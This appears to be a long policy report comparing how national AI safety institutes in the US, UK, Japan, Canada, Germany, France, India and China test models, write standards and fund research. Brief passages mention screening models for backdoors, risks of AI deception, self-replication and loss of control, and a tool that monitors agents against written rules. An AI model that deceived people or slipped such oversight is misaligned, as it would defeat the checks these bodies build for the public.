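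The British government has not chosen that route so far. In October Narayan was preparing to say that AI companies could not be left to regulate themselves. But Narayan's proposed amendments to a cybersecurity bill, as Butcher describes them, would tighten the rules on reporting AI-related breaches for operators of critical infrastructure and would not require developers to submit models for testing.

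Cavanaugh and Camilleri also point to growing competition from other public bodies and American non-profits, which may outgrow the institute. They think it can do much more than test models before release. Inspect could become the standard software for a British industry of private AI testers, and the institute could help set the requirements for firms that test AI used in critical infrastructure. It could also study how to identify AI agents and trace their actions. They warn against spreading its technical staff too thinly and do not want it to become a research funder, although it already gives some grants. Their proposals would make the institute less dependent on Washington, but would also make its work more like that of a standards and measurement body.

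Tests can also become too easy for the strongest models. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish, so the institute can no longer use that simulation to distinguish the strongest models by how far they get. In the comparison of open and closed models, only 8 of the 70 narrow tasks were at expert level. The institute also reported in 2026 that the length of cyber task a model can complete alone was doubling every few months.

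## How does an institute built as a standards and measurement body work?

A standards and measurement body writes for outsiders from the start, such as a bank engineer who has to check a chatbot or an official who decides whether a ministry may buy one. The American and Japanese institutes are the main examples, although the American one now only partly fits the type. UK AISI, by contrast, wrote its testing software for its own evaluations, and other evaluators adopted it later.

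### What a measurement body produces

Two laboratories can't compare results if they use the same word for different things, so much of a standards body's work is defining terms. On 9 November 2026 NIST published a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI systems and defences against them. The taxonomy sorts attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage in a system's life at which they occur, and what the attacker wants, knows and can do (NIST, 2026). Later standards are meant to draw on this vocabulary.

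Test methods set out how to turn a model's answers into a meaningful score. If a model gets 80 of a benchmark's 100 questions right, its benchmark accuracy, or score on that fixed set, is exactly 80 per cent. A buyer usually cares more about its generalized accuracy, the score to expect on all questions of that kind, of which the 100 are only a sample. If the sample is random, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100), or 0.04, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 72 to 88 per cent. ExecutiveGov reports that NIST distinguishes these two measures and favours generalized linear mixed models for estimating performance. These statistical models can estimate question difficulty and the AI system's ability together, and they quantify uncertainty more precisely if the analyst specifies them correctly.

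NIST also supplies reference materials, which are samples with known properties that laboratories use to check their instruments. The nearest equivalent in AI is a set of test questions that developers have not seen, because public questions may be in a model's training data. Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that NIST's AI Technology Evaluation will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas.

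Voluntary guidance describes good practice without obliging anyone to follow it. In October 2026, US CAISI joined several security agencies to issue advice on preparing for and managing AI incidents (NSA, 2026). In November it opened NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) for comment. Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from using an AI system. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's replacement for the term "artificial intelligence". *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) describes NASA's hurry to comply with the order that imposed the new term.

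### From draft to adoption

NIST AI 800-2 is a guideline on automated benchmark evaluations, which are tests that software can run and score. US CAISI wrote the first draft, drawing on its experience of testing frontier models with American companies and on NIST's measurement research. The guideline has a glossary and three parts, on choosing a benchmark that suits the purpose, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results.

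NIST published the draft on 30 January 2026 and gave the public 60 days to comment. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* asked which practices were established and which were still emerging, what was missing or wrong, and when a benchmark was less useful than another kind of test. Anyone could reply by email, in any form. The centre did not plan to publish the replies, so outsiders will find it hard to trace a change in the text to whoever asked for it.

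The next step is revision, which can take several rounds. In 2024 the American institute published a draft of AI 800-1, its guideline on managing the misuse of powerful models. The trade association SIIA (2024) asked it to pay more attention to differences between models and to address the whole supply chain, not only developers. The institute later issued a second public draft. NIST's news list for the centre, which runs to late November 2026, includes no final version of either guideline.

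NIST also needs to revise guidelines it finished long ago. In May 2026, it held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the report published nearly six months later in November, lists updating the agency's guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents as future work.

A finished NIST guideline becomes a standard in the strict sense only through consensus and approval by a recognised body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Araujo and colleagues therefore distinguish developing standards (working out good practice) from setting them (turning that practice into rules that people can act on and sometimes enforce). An ISO committee may take up NIST's text, but a guideline can also gain force without formal approval if a company makes it internal policy or a large customer writes it into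 contracts. US CAISI has agreed with the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, to support the evaluation of AI during procurement. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advises financial institutions to engage early with the centre's work on AI agents, before the resulting standards influence procurement and supervision.

Other governments can adopt a guideline too. NIST published the finished version of its AI Risk Management Framework, a general guide to making AI trustworthy, in January 2023. Fifteen months later, in April 2024, Japan's institute issued a crosswalk, a document that matches the provisions of Japan's AI guidelines for business with those of the framework. AI 800-2, by contrast, was still a draft ten months after it first appeared.

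### US CAISI's tasks and agreements

Much of US CAISI's current work comes from the AI Action Plan, which the Trump administration released in July 2025. IFP sorts the tasks in the plan, together with those in the commerce secretary's announcement of the centre, into four groups:

- bringing experts on frontier AI into government
- developing evaluations and standards
- monitoring AI progress and running evaluations
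- sharing findings, shaping international standards and working with industry

The tasks range from hackathons to checking foreign models for backdoors, which are hidden ways to make a system misbehave. The plan is a set of recommendations that agencies have no legal duty to carry out.

Because the centre can't compel companies to cooperate, it signs agreements with them. The first two, in August 2024, were with OpenAI and Anthropic. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These cover testing before and after release, and research on capabilities and security. The article also says the earlier partnerships were renegotiated to fit the commerce secretary's directives, so a change in government priorities can change a developer's agreement with the centre.

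The AI Agent Standards Initiative, launched in February 2026, is closer to traditional standards work. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks for its user, often by operating other software. Agents from different companies need common rules to deal with one another safely. According to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the centre will help industry develop standards and strengthen the American position in international standards bodies. It will also support open-source protocols and advance research on the security and identity of agents. Identity matters because a bank, for example, has to know who an agent is acting for when it moves money.

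NIST set four deadlines for outside input on this work within 25 days. Comments on the security of agents were due on 9 March, submissions for listening sessions on 20 March, input on AI 800-2 on 31 March and comments on an identity paper on 2 April. A large developer can assign staff to each of them, but a small company or a university group may have to choose, which could tilt the resulting guidance towards the firms with the most staff to spare.

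### How far is US CAISI a hybrid?

The centre's recent output is mostly evaluations. Of the six newest items on NIST's news list in late November 2026, four concerned tests of models and two were guidance. The tested models include the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. The list probably understates the amount of testing, since much of it is private.

The centre's mandate also emphasises evaluation over standards. Four of the six tasks NIST gives it involve evaluating AI systems. It is to "lead" evaluations, but to work with other parts of NIST or assist industry on guidelines and standards. In slides from March 2026, NIST (2026) lists five focus areas for the centre, none of which mentions standards or measurement. They include the adoption of American AI, its protection from adversaries and competition with China.

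The White House has also drawn the centre into decisions about new models. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, reports that an executive order of 2 June called for a voluntary framework to test whether frontier models can carry out cyberattacks, and that officials finished it by August. Reuters (2026), in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, reports that the centre plays a role in the administration's framework for testing models before deployment. The article summarises a report in The Information that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House to be nearer to its decisions on AI, which suggests that writing standards was not their main job.

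The centre is still arguably a standards body. AI 800-2 came partly out of its tests, so some of its staff's testing time also contributes to its guidance. IFP estimated that developing evaluations and standards would cost the centre more than running evaluations. But IFP expects most of the early technical work to go into building tests, which an in-house evaluator also has to do.

On this evidence, US CAISI is a hybrid that now puts testing first, and "standards and measurement body" describes NIST as a whole better than the centre. Figures on how the centre's staff divide their time could change that judgement. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory has its own AI programme, which IFP says overlaps with much of the centre's remit. Comparisons with Japan's work on standards should therefore count all of NIST, but it makes sense to start with the centre alone when comparing American and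 British testing.

### Japan's institute

Japan's institute sits inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a government body that also works on cybersecurity and digital skills. In 2024 it fit this type more closely than the American institute did, because it had ruled out doing its own research and development. Araujo and colleagues found that it planned to survey AI safety, examine evaluation methods, create standards, and gather the latest information from industry and universities in one place. It also hoped to improve conditions for Japanese business.

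An institute like this can be useful with few engineers. The crosswalk, for example, saves a Japanese company that follows Japan's guidelines from having to work out how they relate to NIST's. But a body that does no research depends on others, and has less to adapt if foreign institutes stop publishing their methods. Even a published test may need work before it gives sensible results in Japanese.

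Araujo and colleagues wrote when the institute was eight months old, so their account is a poor guide to its present size and cannot show whether it still leaves research to others. Japan takes part in the International Network, which completed its first guide to good practice in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute. The Japanese government's purchasing guideline may also help the institute get its guidance adopted within Japan. If officials base the guideline's product checks on the institute's methods, its guidance will reach every company that wants to sell to the state.

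### Why adoption is hard to measure and to credit

A measurement body succeeds only when other people change what they do. That takes longer than telling a developer about a flaw, which an evaluator can do the same week it finds one. In *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, a report for NIST, Lane (2026) notes that AI standards will often arrive after the technology is already on the market, especially for generative AI. She found very little earlier work on whether standards of any kind achieve their goals. One reason is that people often treat finishing a standard as the goal.

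Comparing companies that adopt a testing guideline with those that don't can overstate its effect, because careful companies are more likely to adopt guidelines. Lane warns that simple comparisons of outcomes can mislead and recommends comparing changes instead. Suppose that adopters reported 10 serious errors per thousand uses of their systems before the guideline and 6 after it, while other companies went from 12 to 10. Adopters now report 4 fewer errors than the others, but they improved by only 2 more, so the estimated effect of the guideline is 2 fewer errors per thousand uses. This estimate assumes that both groups would have improved equally without the guideline.

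Deciding which body deserves the credit is harder still. Many AI products draw on several standards, and an innovation may not depend on any of them. A company might combine a NIST guideline with an ISO standard, UK AISI's software and its own engineers' ideas. The Risk Management Framework raises the same problem inside one agency. Its adoption in Japan is probably the clearest foreign success in American AI guidance, but NIST published the framework ten months before the American institute existed. Anyone who credited that success to US CAISI would be measuring NIST's reputation. A comparison could also count the crosswalk twice, as an output of Japan's institute and as an adoption of NIST's work.

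Lane mentions simpler indicators, such as whether a regulation cites a standard, how many laboratories are accredited for a test procedure and how many products have a certificate. NIST already runs a laboratory accreditation programme, so it could count the laboratories accredited for AI tests if it added those tests to the programme. These indicators are more informative than the number of guidelines published, but they miss companies that follow a guideline without telling anyone. A low count is also hard to interpret. Lane points out that companies may ignore a standard because they have never heard of it or because it doesn't suit their needs, and only the second reason reflects badly on the standard's content.

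### Do these institutes duplicate existing standards bodies?

ISO, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and similar organisations were writing technical standards long before governments set up AI safety institutes. They have established procedures and a legitimacy that a new national body lacks. Araujo and colleagues report the objection that institutes may repeat this work, add bureaucracy and leave it unclear who is responsible for what. China's experience gives this objection some support. A Chinese standards committee, TC260, published guidance on testing generative AI without an AI safety institute. The guidance named deception of humans, self-replication and help with biological weapons among the long-term risks, but it prescribed no specific measures against them.

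The usual reply is that the older standards bodies are too slow, because they have to include many parties and reach consensus while developers release new frontier models every few months. An institute can bring specialists and money to the early stages, then pass its results to the older bodies for approval. Araujo and colleagues think this would combine expertise with legitimacy, although it could also slow the institutes down.

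The American record only partly supports the claim about speed. US CAISI can publish a first draft quickly, but AI 800-1 went through two public drafts without a final version appearing on NIST's list. An engineer who needs to run a benchmark this month can still follow the advice in the draft of AI 800-2, but a regulator or purchasing office would usually want something more settled.

A better reply is that the older bodies had left a gap. Lane quotes NIST's finding that relatively few projects of the main ISO and IEC committee on AI had been about measurement. Some institutes also know things that a standards committee does not, because developers let them test models before release. AI 800-2 drew on that kind of experience. The argument is stronger for US CAISI than for an institute that does no testing or research of its own. Such an institute would have to show that it adds something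 to its country's existing standards bodies.

Britain has avoided much of the problem by dividing the work. Araujo and colleagues found that, as of 2024, UK AISI concentrated on developing test methods and left setting standards to the AI Standards Hub, which the Alan Turing Institute leads. A comparison based only on UK AISI would therefore understate Britain's work on standards.

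## How does an institute that funds outside research work?

Canada's institute is the main example of a research-funding programme. The Logic reported that the April 2024 federal budget allocated C$50 million to it. The government launched the institute that November inside the federal innovation department and spread the money over five years, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024).

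A small office in the department handles policy and international work, and other organisations do the research. Just over half the money, C$27 million, goes to the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a Toronto charity that also runs the national AI research strategy. CIFAR passes it on to university researchers who propose their own projects. The National Research Council, a federal research organisation, runs a second set of projects on questions the government chooses.

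### From budget to paper

The department pays CIFAR under a contribution agreement, which gives a recipient public money for stated purposes. The agreement runs from 8 November 2024 to 31 March 2029, according to its entry in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Grants and Contributions*. The expected results include new scientific knowledge, trained people and "knowledge resources" for policymakers. None has a numerical target, so it would be hard to show in 2029 that the programme had failed.

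CIFAR then invites proposals. Its *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety* (2025) called for work led by social scientists and humanities scholars. Applicants had from 3 October to 14 November 2025 to describe a project in seven pages, and the lead researchers had to hold a faculty post at a Canadian university. A research council and outside experts scored each proposal, giving 35 per cent of the marks for potential impact on society, 25 per cent for originality and significance, 15 per cent for the researchers' record, 15 per cent for feasibility and 10 per cent for the mix of disciplines. CIFAR expected to decide in January and wanted projects to start by the end of March. It planned to fund up to six projects and eventually chose eight.

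By then CIFAR had announced four sets of awards:

| Announced | Programme | Projects | Size of each award |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Catalyst grants, first round | 10 | C$100,000 for one year |
| November 2025 | Solution Networks | 2 | C$700,000 over two years |
| February 2026 | Canadian projects in the UK-led Alignment Project | 4 | C$165,000 for one year, with a possible second |
| March 2026 | Catalyst projects, second round | 8 | Up to C$70,000 a year for up to two years |

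*A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) puts the money "deployed" in 2025 at C$2.4 million. That is the full value of the first two sets of awards, 12 in all, although the two networks have until late 2027 to spend theirs. Without renewals, all 24 awards come to at most about C$4.2 million, so CIFAR had announced less than a sixth of its C$27 million about a third of the way through the agreement. CIFAR has also called for up to three more networks, with a deadline of 21 April 2026, according to *CIFAR*, an entry in Memorial University's list of funding competitions.

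The funded research covers a wide range of subjects. *CIFAR launches new AI safety Networks to address synthetic evidence* (Brooks, 2025) describes one network building a free tool to help courts spot fabricated evidence and another writing the first safety benchmarks for Nigerian Pidgin, which more than 140 million people speak. The eight projects in *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety* (Davidson, 2026) include experiments on whether a chatbot's apparent empathy distorts medical judgement. Little of this work, though useful, would help an official decide whether a new frontier model is dangerous.

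One project from the first round is closer to that question. *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (Brooks, 2025) lists a grant to Sheila McIlraith of the University of Toronto for turning the rules that AI agents should follow into a form that people can inspect and software can check. In November 2026 McIlraith's group published a paper on much the same problem, and its acknowledgements list a Catalyst grant, probably the one from June 2025, among several sources of funding.

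In *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance*, Pitis, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to check an agent's actions against a long list of written rules. The model processes the agent's conversation once, then answers "yes", "no" or "not applicable" for each rule separately. Because the rules don't affect one another, a user can add hundreds without changing the earlier answers. On a single H100 chip, the model checked 1,000 rules in under two seconds. After further training for the task, it beat GPT-5.4 on a synthetic test with 52 criteria drawn from five regulations. Someone still has to translate each regulation into yes-or-no questions, and the group leaves a general method for that to future work.

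The paper appeared 17 months after the grant and about two and a half years after the budget. The group released the model, its training data and the code, so any institute can use them for free. But a released tool adds to the Canadian government's capacity only if someone in government knows about it and can run it. Nobody can say how much of the paper the C$100,000 bought, since other funders also paid for the group's work.

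### Who gets the grants

Each of the ten projects in the first round included at least one Canada CIFAR AI Chair, a researcher whom CIFAR already supports under the national AI strategy. One was Yoshua Bengio. The chairs would have been doing research anyway, so the grants may have redirected existing work more than they added to it. The clearest additions are junior researchers, since each grant could support up to two postdoctoral fellows, or up to 20 across the round.

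Only two of the eight projects in the second round list a chair, and the others bring in people from fields such as political science and psychology. This suggests that the later, smaller grants did more to widen the field, although researchers new to AI safety may take longer to produce something a government can use.

Some of the capacity is in organisations that the institute doesn't control, so a count of federal employees would miss it. Davidson's highlights of 2025 include a study of 11 leading AI models by the Vector Institute in Toronto and work on companion chatbots at Mila in Montreal. Neither is on the published lists of grants, so the programme seems to support its partner institutes in other ways too. Amii, the national AI institute in Alberta, built a five-person team for trust and safety in 2025, according to *Amii Trust & Safety* (Lefaivre Škopac, 2026).

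### Grants inside an in-house evaluator

UK AISI also funds outside research. Its largest scheme, the Alignment Project, is much bigger than Canada's and opened in July 2025 with just over £15 million for alignment research. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compares this with the about $12 million that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the area, had put into such research the year before.

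The first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Staff shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers then assessed the full proposals, and 60 projects won funding, about one in 13 of the original applications. By then the fund had grown to £27 million, an average of £450,000 per project.

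Choosing projects takes few people relative to the money involved. Suppose each first application takes an hour to read and each full proposal takes a day. The whole round would then take about 1,600 hours, or roughly a year's work for one person. Real rounds need more, because several people read each proposal and someone has to manage the grants afterwards, but a team of testers that spent £27 million would be far larger.

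The £27 million includes £5.6 million from OpenAI and money from other backers, among them Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, private foundations, and the Canadian and Australian institutes. Canada's contribution is the C$1 million described in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026). CIFAR counts the four Canadian projects among its own, and they are probably among the British 60 as well, so adding the two countries' totals could count them twice. OpenAI's contribution creates a conflict of interest because UK AISI tests the company's models. The conflict is limited because the money goes to outside researchers and not to the testers, but an institute that came to rely on such gifts might find it harder to publish an unwelcome result.

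UK AISI has two smaller schemes. The first funds research on risks to systems such as hospitals and energy grids, and the AI Security Institute's *Grants* page lists 20 projects under it. The second is the Challenge Fund, worth £5 million according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. It offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project, on the condition that the research would not happen without the grant. CIFAR's scoring criteria include no similar condition.

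These grants are more useful because the institute has its own testers. Each shortlisted applicant to the Challenge Fund works with a member of the institute's staff, who knows which questions the testers can't yet answer, and the testers may use the results when they test real models. CIFAR has expert reviewers but no testing team of its own to use the results.

Grant programmes are also easy to stop. When UK AISI announced the 60 awards in February 2026, it said that applications for another round would open that summer. It now says on its *The Alignment Project* page that a similar programme in 2026 is "unlikely", although it expects to run other academic grants. A government can cut this part of an institute's work without changing its headcount.

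### An urgent question from a minister

If a minister wants to know within days whether a newly released model could help someone attack a power station, an in-house evaluator can assign its testers to the question the same day. A funder would have to find someone else to answer it, and its usual procedure is much too slow. CIFAR's second Catalyst call allowed almost six months between opening and the latest start date. The Challenge Fund is faster, but its stages still take eight to ten weeks from application to decision.

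Existing grantees might have the skills to help with an urgent request from a minister, but the Catalyst call doesn't require them to put their research aside for one. They must only send CIFAR a report after the first year and another within 45 days of the project's end, give a short online talk, and present at an annual meeting. UK AISI supervises Challenge Fund recipients more closely, since it pays them monthly in arrears and only after they report on milestones. Those milestones still concern the project in the grant agreement, not urgent requests.

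A funder could solve part of this with a standing contract. It might pay a university team to keep a few weeks a year free, with a response time and security clearance arranged in advance. The team would also need computing power and, if the model were still unreleased, the developer's permission. Researchers would lose time for their own ideas and perhaps the right to publish their findings. The contract could also reduce the programme's independence from government, which CIFAR presents as one of its strengths. Such a contract would suit a few teams with testing skills, but not a sociologist studying political chatbots.

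Canada has partly done this through the National Research Council. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the minister, counts 13 projects there, on subjects such as deepfake detection, the risks of autonomous agents and methods for testing AI models. The government chooses the research questions, so it could presumably change them in an emergency. The institute has also signed a memorandum with the Canadian developer Cohere on safety research and testing. It is unclear how quickly the council could test a model from an American company.

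Testing was in the institute's mandate from the start, but in 2024 a senior official told The Logic that the government was still deciding which risks to test for and whether to test before release. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, published in June 2026, puts more emphasis on testing. It promises the institute another C$50 million to track emerging risks, advance technical research and carry out "transparent evaluations of AI models". Canada will have a body that can answer the minister if most of that money is spent on employing testers as public staff.

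### Where the payroll ends

Singapore also combines public money with university researchers, but its institute grew out of an existing university centre. In 2022 the government spent S$50 million on setting up the Digital Trust Centre, which became the institute two years later. The grant was originally for research on trust in digital technology in general, so treating it as an AI safety budget would overstate what Singapore has set aside for that work.

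The Singaporean institute is better described as a laboratory than a funder. It is known for its own researchers' work, such as their early attack on a frontier model's safeguards. It also led joint tests with UK AISI of models in several languages, to which Canada contributed Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu. Figures on how much of its money it passes to other groups could change this judgement.

Canada and Singapore differ partly in whom they count as part of their institutes. A researcher who studies AI safety at Mila with money from CIFAR is outside Canada's institute, while someone who does the same work at the centre in Singapore belongs to Singapore's. If Canada named Mila as its institute, the institute's headcount would jump without any new research.

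Adding grantees to the Canadian total would not fix this. CIFAR says its programme involved more than 55 experts in 2025, but many of them are professors who also teach and run other projects, so they amount to far fewer than 55 full-time staff. Some will move to companies or abroad, and most of the first grants lasted only a year. It would be fairer to count the months of work the grants paid for, and to note separately how many of those people the government could call on at short notice.

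Research money can also bypass the institute. In September 2026 the Canadian government said it was investing C$150 million in LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that Bengio founded to build a safer kind of AI model. Germany is adding €100 million (Yoon, 2026, *Canada is investing $150M to make AI safer. Will it work?*). The Canadian share alone is three times the institute's first five-year budget, and it is unclear whether any of it passes through the institute. Bengio had received one of the first C$100,000 Catalyst grants, and LawZero won one of the Alignment Project's 60 awards. Those small grants probably do not explain the large investment, because Bengio was famous long before either programme existed.

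## How does an institute made of existing agencies work?

The institutes in France, Germany and India leave most of their work to staff employed by other organisations. In the simplest form of this design, a small secretariat hands out tasks to agencies or laboratories, which keep their own staff, budgets and legal duties. Suppose a French minister wants to know whether a new model could help someone break into a hospital's computers. The secretariat could ask the national cybersecurity agency to test the model's hacking ability, ask the national measurement laboratory to check the test, and combine their findings in one report. But it doesn't employ the testers, so if the cybersecurity agency has more urgent work, the secretariat can only try to persuade it or ask a minister to step in.

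UK AISI's management can choose a test, assign staff to it and discuss the results with foreign partners. In a coordination network, these jobs may fall to different bodies.

| Country | Who decides | Who tests or does research | Who speaks abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | National Security Council (founding decision), digital and interior ministries | Cybersecurity office and network regulator | Cybersecurity office before the launch, unclear since |
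| France | Defence and security secretariat, with the enterprise directorate | Four member bodies | Unclear |
| India | IndiaAI Mission, a government programme | Universities, companies and other partners | Unclear |
| China | Unclear | Member institutions | The members, through a joint association |

### Germany's first twelve weeks

Germany's National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to establish the country's institute. The council brings together security knowledge from different parts of the government. The chancellor chairs it, according to the German Federal Government's *Germany gets a National Security Council*. Its rules, printed in a Bundestag document, let it make final decisions unless the constitution or a federal law requires the whole government to decide. It could therefore start the institute without waiting for parliament, as long as the institute needed no new legal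 powers.

Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) reported that the Council wanted to pool the government's capacity to analyse modern AI models and their risks. Some of that capacity already existed at the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). Newswav's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute* reported that the BSI had led the government's work on AI security and had taken part in an international meeting on AI safety standards in Seoul the previous December. The BSI was also in contact with Anthropic about Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws, although the German government had no access to it at first.

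The BSI covers cybersecurity in the nucleus of the virtual institute, while the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur, or BNetzA), which also regulates electricity, telecommunications and railways, covers safety more broadly. Pralle and colleagues reported that a spokesperson for the digital ministry said in early August that the nucleus was already working. The formal announcement followed on 31 August, when the institute started work in Berlin without a photo call or ceremony, according to dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026).

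*Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (Invest in Berlin, 2026), a notice on the city's business-promotion site, says the digital and interior ministries founded the institute jointly. It reports that the two agencies are examining leading models, mainly for what the models can do in cyberattacks and increasingly for the risk that people lose control of them. The institute was already in contact with its French and British counterparts and the EU AI Office.

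The German government has apparently not announced how many people work on the institute's tasks. Fame Systems' *Germany Launches AI Safety Institute AISI to Assess AI Risks* (2026), an unsigned article on a company website, reports that the announcement gave neither a number of posts nor a budget, and that the two ministries had not answered a question about either. The source is weak, but the official accounts do not contradict it.

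### What Germany has not settled

The institute's scope is not yet settled. Pralle and colleagues read the Council's decision as mainly about cybersecurity, while the nucleus also covers safety. The scope will grow in the planned second phase, and the institute is also supposed to pass security findings to businesses and civil society.

It is also unclear which models the institute should examine. It could adopt the EU AI Act's category of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk, but Pralle and colleagues point out that this would leave out specialised models, such as one trained on genomes that could help someone design a dangerous pathogen. A very broad definition could spread a small staff over too many systems. Developers also need an answer before they share an unreleased model, since they will want to know whether the institute's remit might later expand towards regulation.

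Pay is a bigger problem in the second phase than in the first. German budget rules generally prevent bodies with federal funding from paying their staff more than comparable federal employees. Borrowed officials stay on their agencies' pay scales, so this rule wouldn't stop the nucleus from starting, but it would limit an institute that wants to recruit from AI companies. *AI Security Institute* (2026), a position paper by the industry association Bitkom, calls for a law that exempts the institute from the rule.

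The institute's legal form could help with this. Pralle and colleagues favour a federally owned company modelled on SPRIND, the federal agency for disruptive innovation. By law, SPRIND can decide to pay more where there are compelling reasons. It can also carry 30 per cent of its annual federal funding into later years. If the German institute received €60 million a year, the lowest of the proposals that Pralle and colleagues cite, the same rule would let it carry €18 million forward. The government could still appoint the company's director and issue instructions.

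The company form does not provide any of these freedoms automatically, so parliament had to write them into SPRIND's law and would have to do the same for the institute. In July 2026 the government told parliament that it could not yet give details of the long-term structure. The location for the second phase is also undecided. Saarland, which lost the first round to Berlin, has offered to cover the institute's rent for a time.

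### France's four members

France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) opened on 31 January 2025, well before Germany's institute. It has four members, according to LNE (2025): LNE itself, the national metrology and testing laboratory; ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency; Inria, the national research institute for computer science; and PEReN, a government centre that gives regulators technical help with digital platforms. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which works under the prime minister, leads INESIA alongside the finance ministry's enterprise directorate, according to Indiplomacy. A government dossier, *Comité interministériel de l’Intelligence artificielle* (2025), presents INESIA as a way to build public trust in AI.

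The members bring different skills. ANSSI knows how attackers break into systems, Inria does research, and LNE had spent more than 15 years measuring AI systems before INESIA opened. The leadership also has more control over some members than others. The defence secretariat can set ANSSI's priorities directly because ANSSI was already part of it, whereas Inria and LNE are separate public bodies with their own management.

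INESIA has published some work under its own name, such as its guidance for evaluators. But a shared name makes it harder to see which members have the capacity. To judge whether France could repeat the work, an outsider needs to know which member's staff did it and whether they had to put off other work to do so.

### India's hub and spokes

India's government describes its institute as a hub-and-spoke model. The institute is part of the IndiaAI Mission, the national AI programme launched in March 2024. According to IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025), universities, research institutions and private companies will join the hub and take up projects under the mission's programme for safe and trusted AI. IndiaAI's page inviting partners also lists start-ups and government ministries. New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine, still described the same model in March 2026.

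The official pages are clearer about who may take part than about who does what. When the electronics minister announced the institute in January 2025, the Press Information Bureau (2025) listed eight projects on privacy and algorithm auditing. One of them, at the Indian Institute of Technology in Jodhpur, concerns machine unlearning, which means removing the influence of particular data from a trained model. The minister named these projects while the government was still setting up the institute, so the institute probably did not choose them.

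It is also unclear who pays the researchers. If the mission funds their projects, India's institute has more in common with Canada's than with Germany's, and "research-funding programme" would be the better label. If the partners pay for most of the work, the institute is a coordination network. Companies also take part, so a firm could help design safety tests while selling the kind of system those tests are meant to check.

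### China's joint representation abroad

China has used a looser arrangement, mainly for dealing with other countries. Around the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Chinese institutions presented the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to other countries' institutes. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under the industry ministry. The association is separate from the Chinese AI Safety Network, which Araujo and colleagues examined in 2024, but has a similar purpose.

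The state's role in the association is unclear. Many of its members are public bodies, and one answers to a ministry, but working at a public university does not make a professor a government representative. There is no good evidence that the association can order a member to test a model, or that it has testers of its own. A foreign institute can use the association to reach several of China's leading laboratories at once, but if it wanted a promise that China would test a particular model, it would have to find out which ministry could make one.

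This also makes China hard to place among the types. The association's members may have more skilled researchers between them than most of the institutes in the International Network, but these Chinese universities and laboratories would have the same researchers if the association did not exist.

### Why choose this design?

An institute made of existing agencies can open quickly. Germany's opened exactly twelve weeks after the Council's decision, which would have been difficult if it had first needed a new law, a building and a round of recruitment. Germany had taken two years after the Seoul summit to reach that decision, so the design saved time only once the politics were settled. The start was probably cheap too, since the agencies were already paying the staff.

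The agencies also have staff, contacts and access to secrets that a new body would need time to acquire. The BSI had its own specialists and foreign contacts before the institute existed. A cybersecurity agency already handles classified documents, while Bitkom wants a legal basis that would give the institute access to them in the medium term.

A separate institute could also duplicate work that others do well. CERTAIN's *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?* quotes Kevin Baum, one of the researchers behind an early proposal for a German institute, warning against building "another centre" that adds to fragmentation. Linking existing agencies does not necessarily avoid this, because it also creates a new body, though a smaller one than a new laboratory.

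### Who answers for the result?

The first argument against building an institute from existing agencies is that it blurs responsibility. If the German institute overlooked a dangerous capability, parliament would have to question two ministries and two agencies, and each could reasonably blame the others. Zinn (2026) describes a neat division of roles, with the Security Council coordinating politically and the BSI as the technical hub, but this doesn't settle who decides when the ministries disagree about a test. Bitkom wants the digital ministry to be clearly in charge, with the chancellery and the interior and defence ministries involved, so that the institute can decide quickly. Giving one ministry the lead in this way seems right and would cost nothing.

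Borrowed staff also have other duties, which may become urgent just when the institute needs them. When a developer releases a model that is very good at hacking, the government needs the BSI's specialists to test it, but they may be busy helping companies and ministries defend themselves against attackers who use it. The institute then depends on an agency that has good reason to deal with the attacks first.

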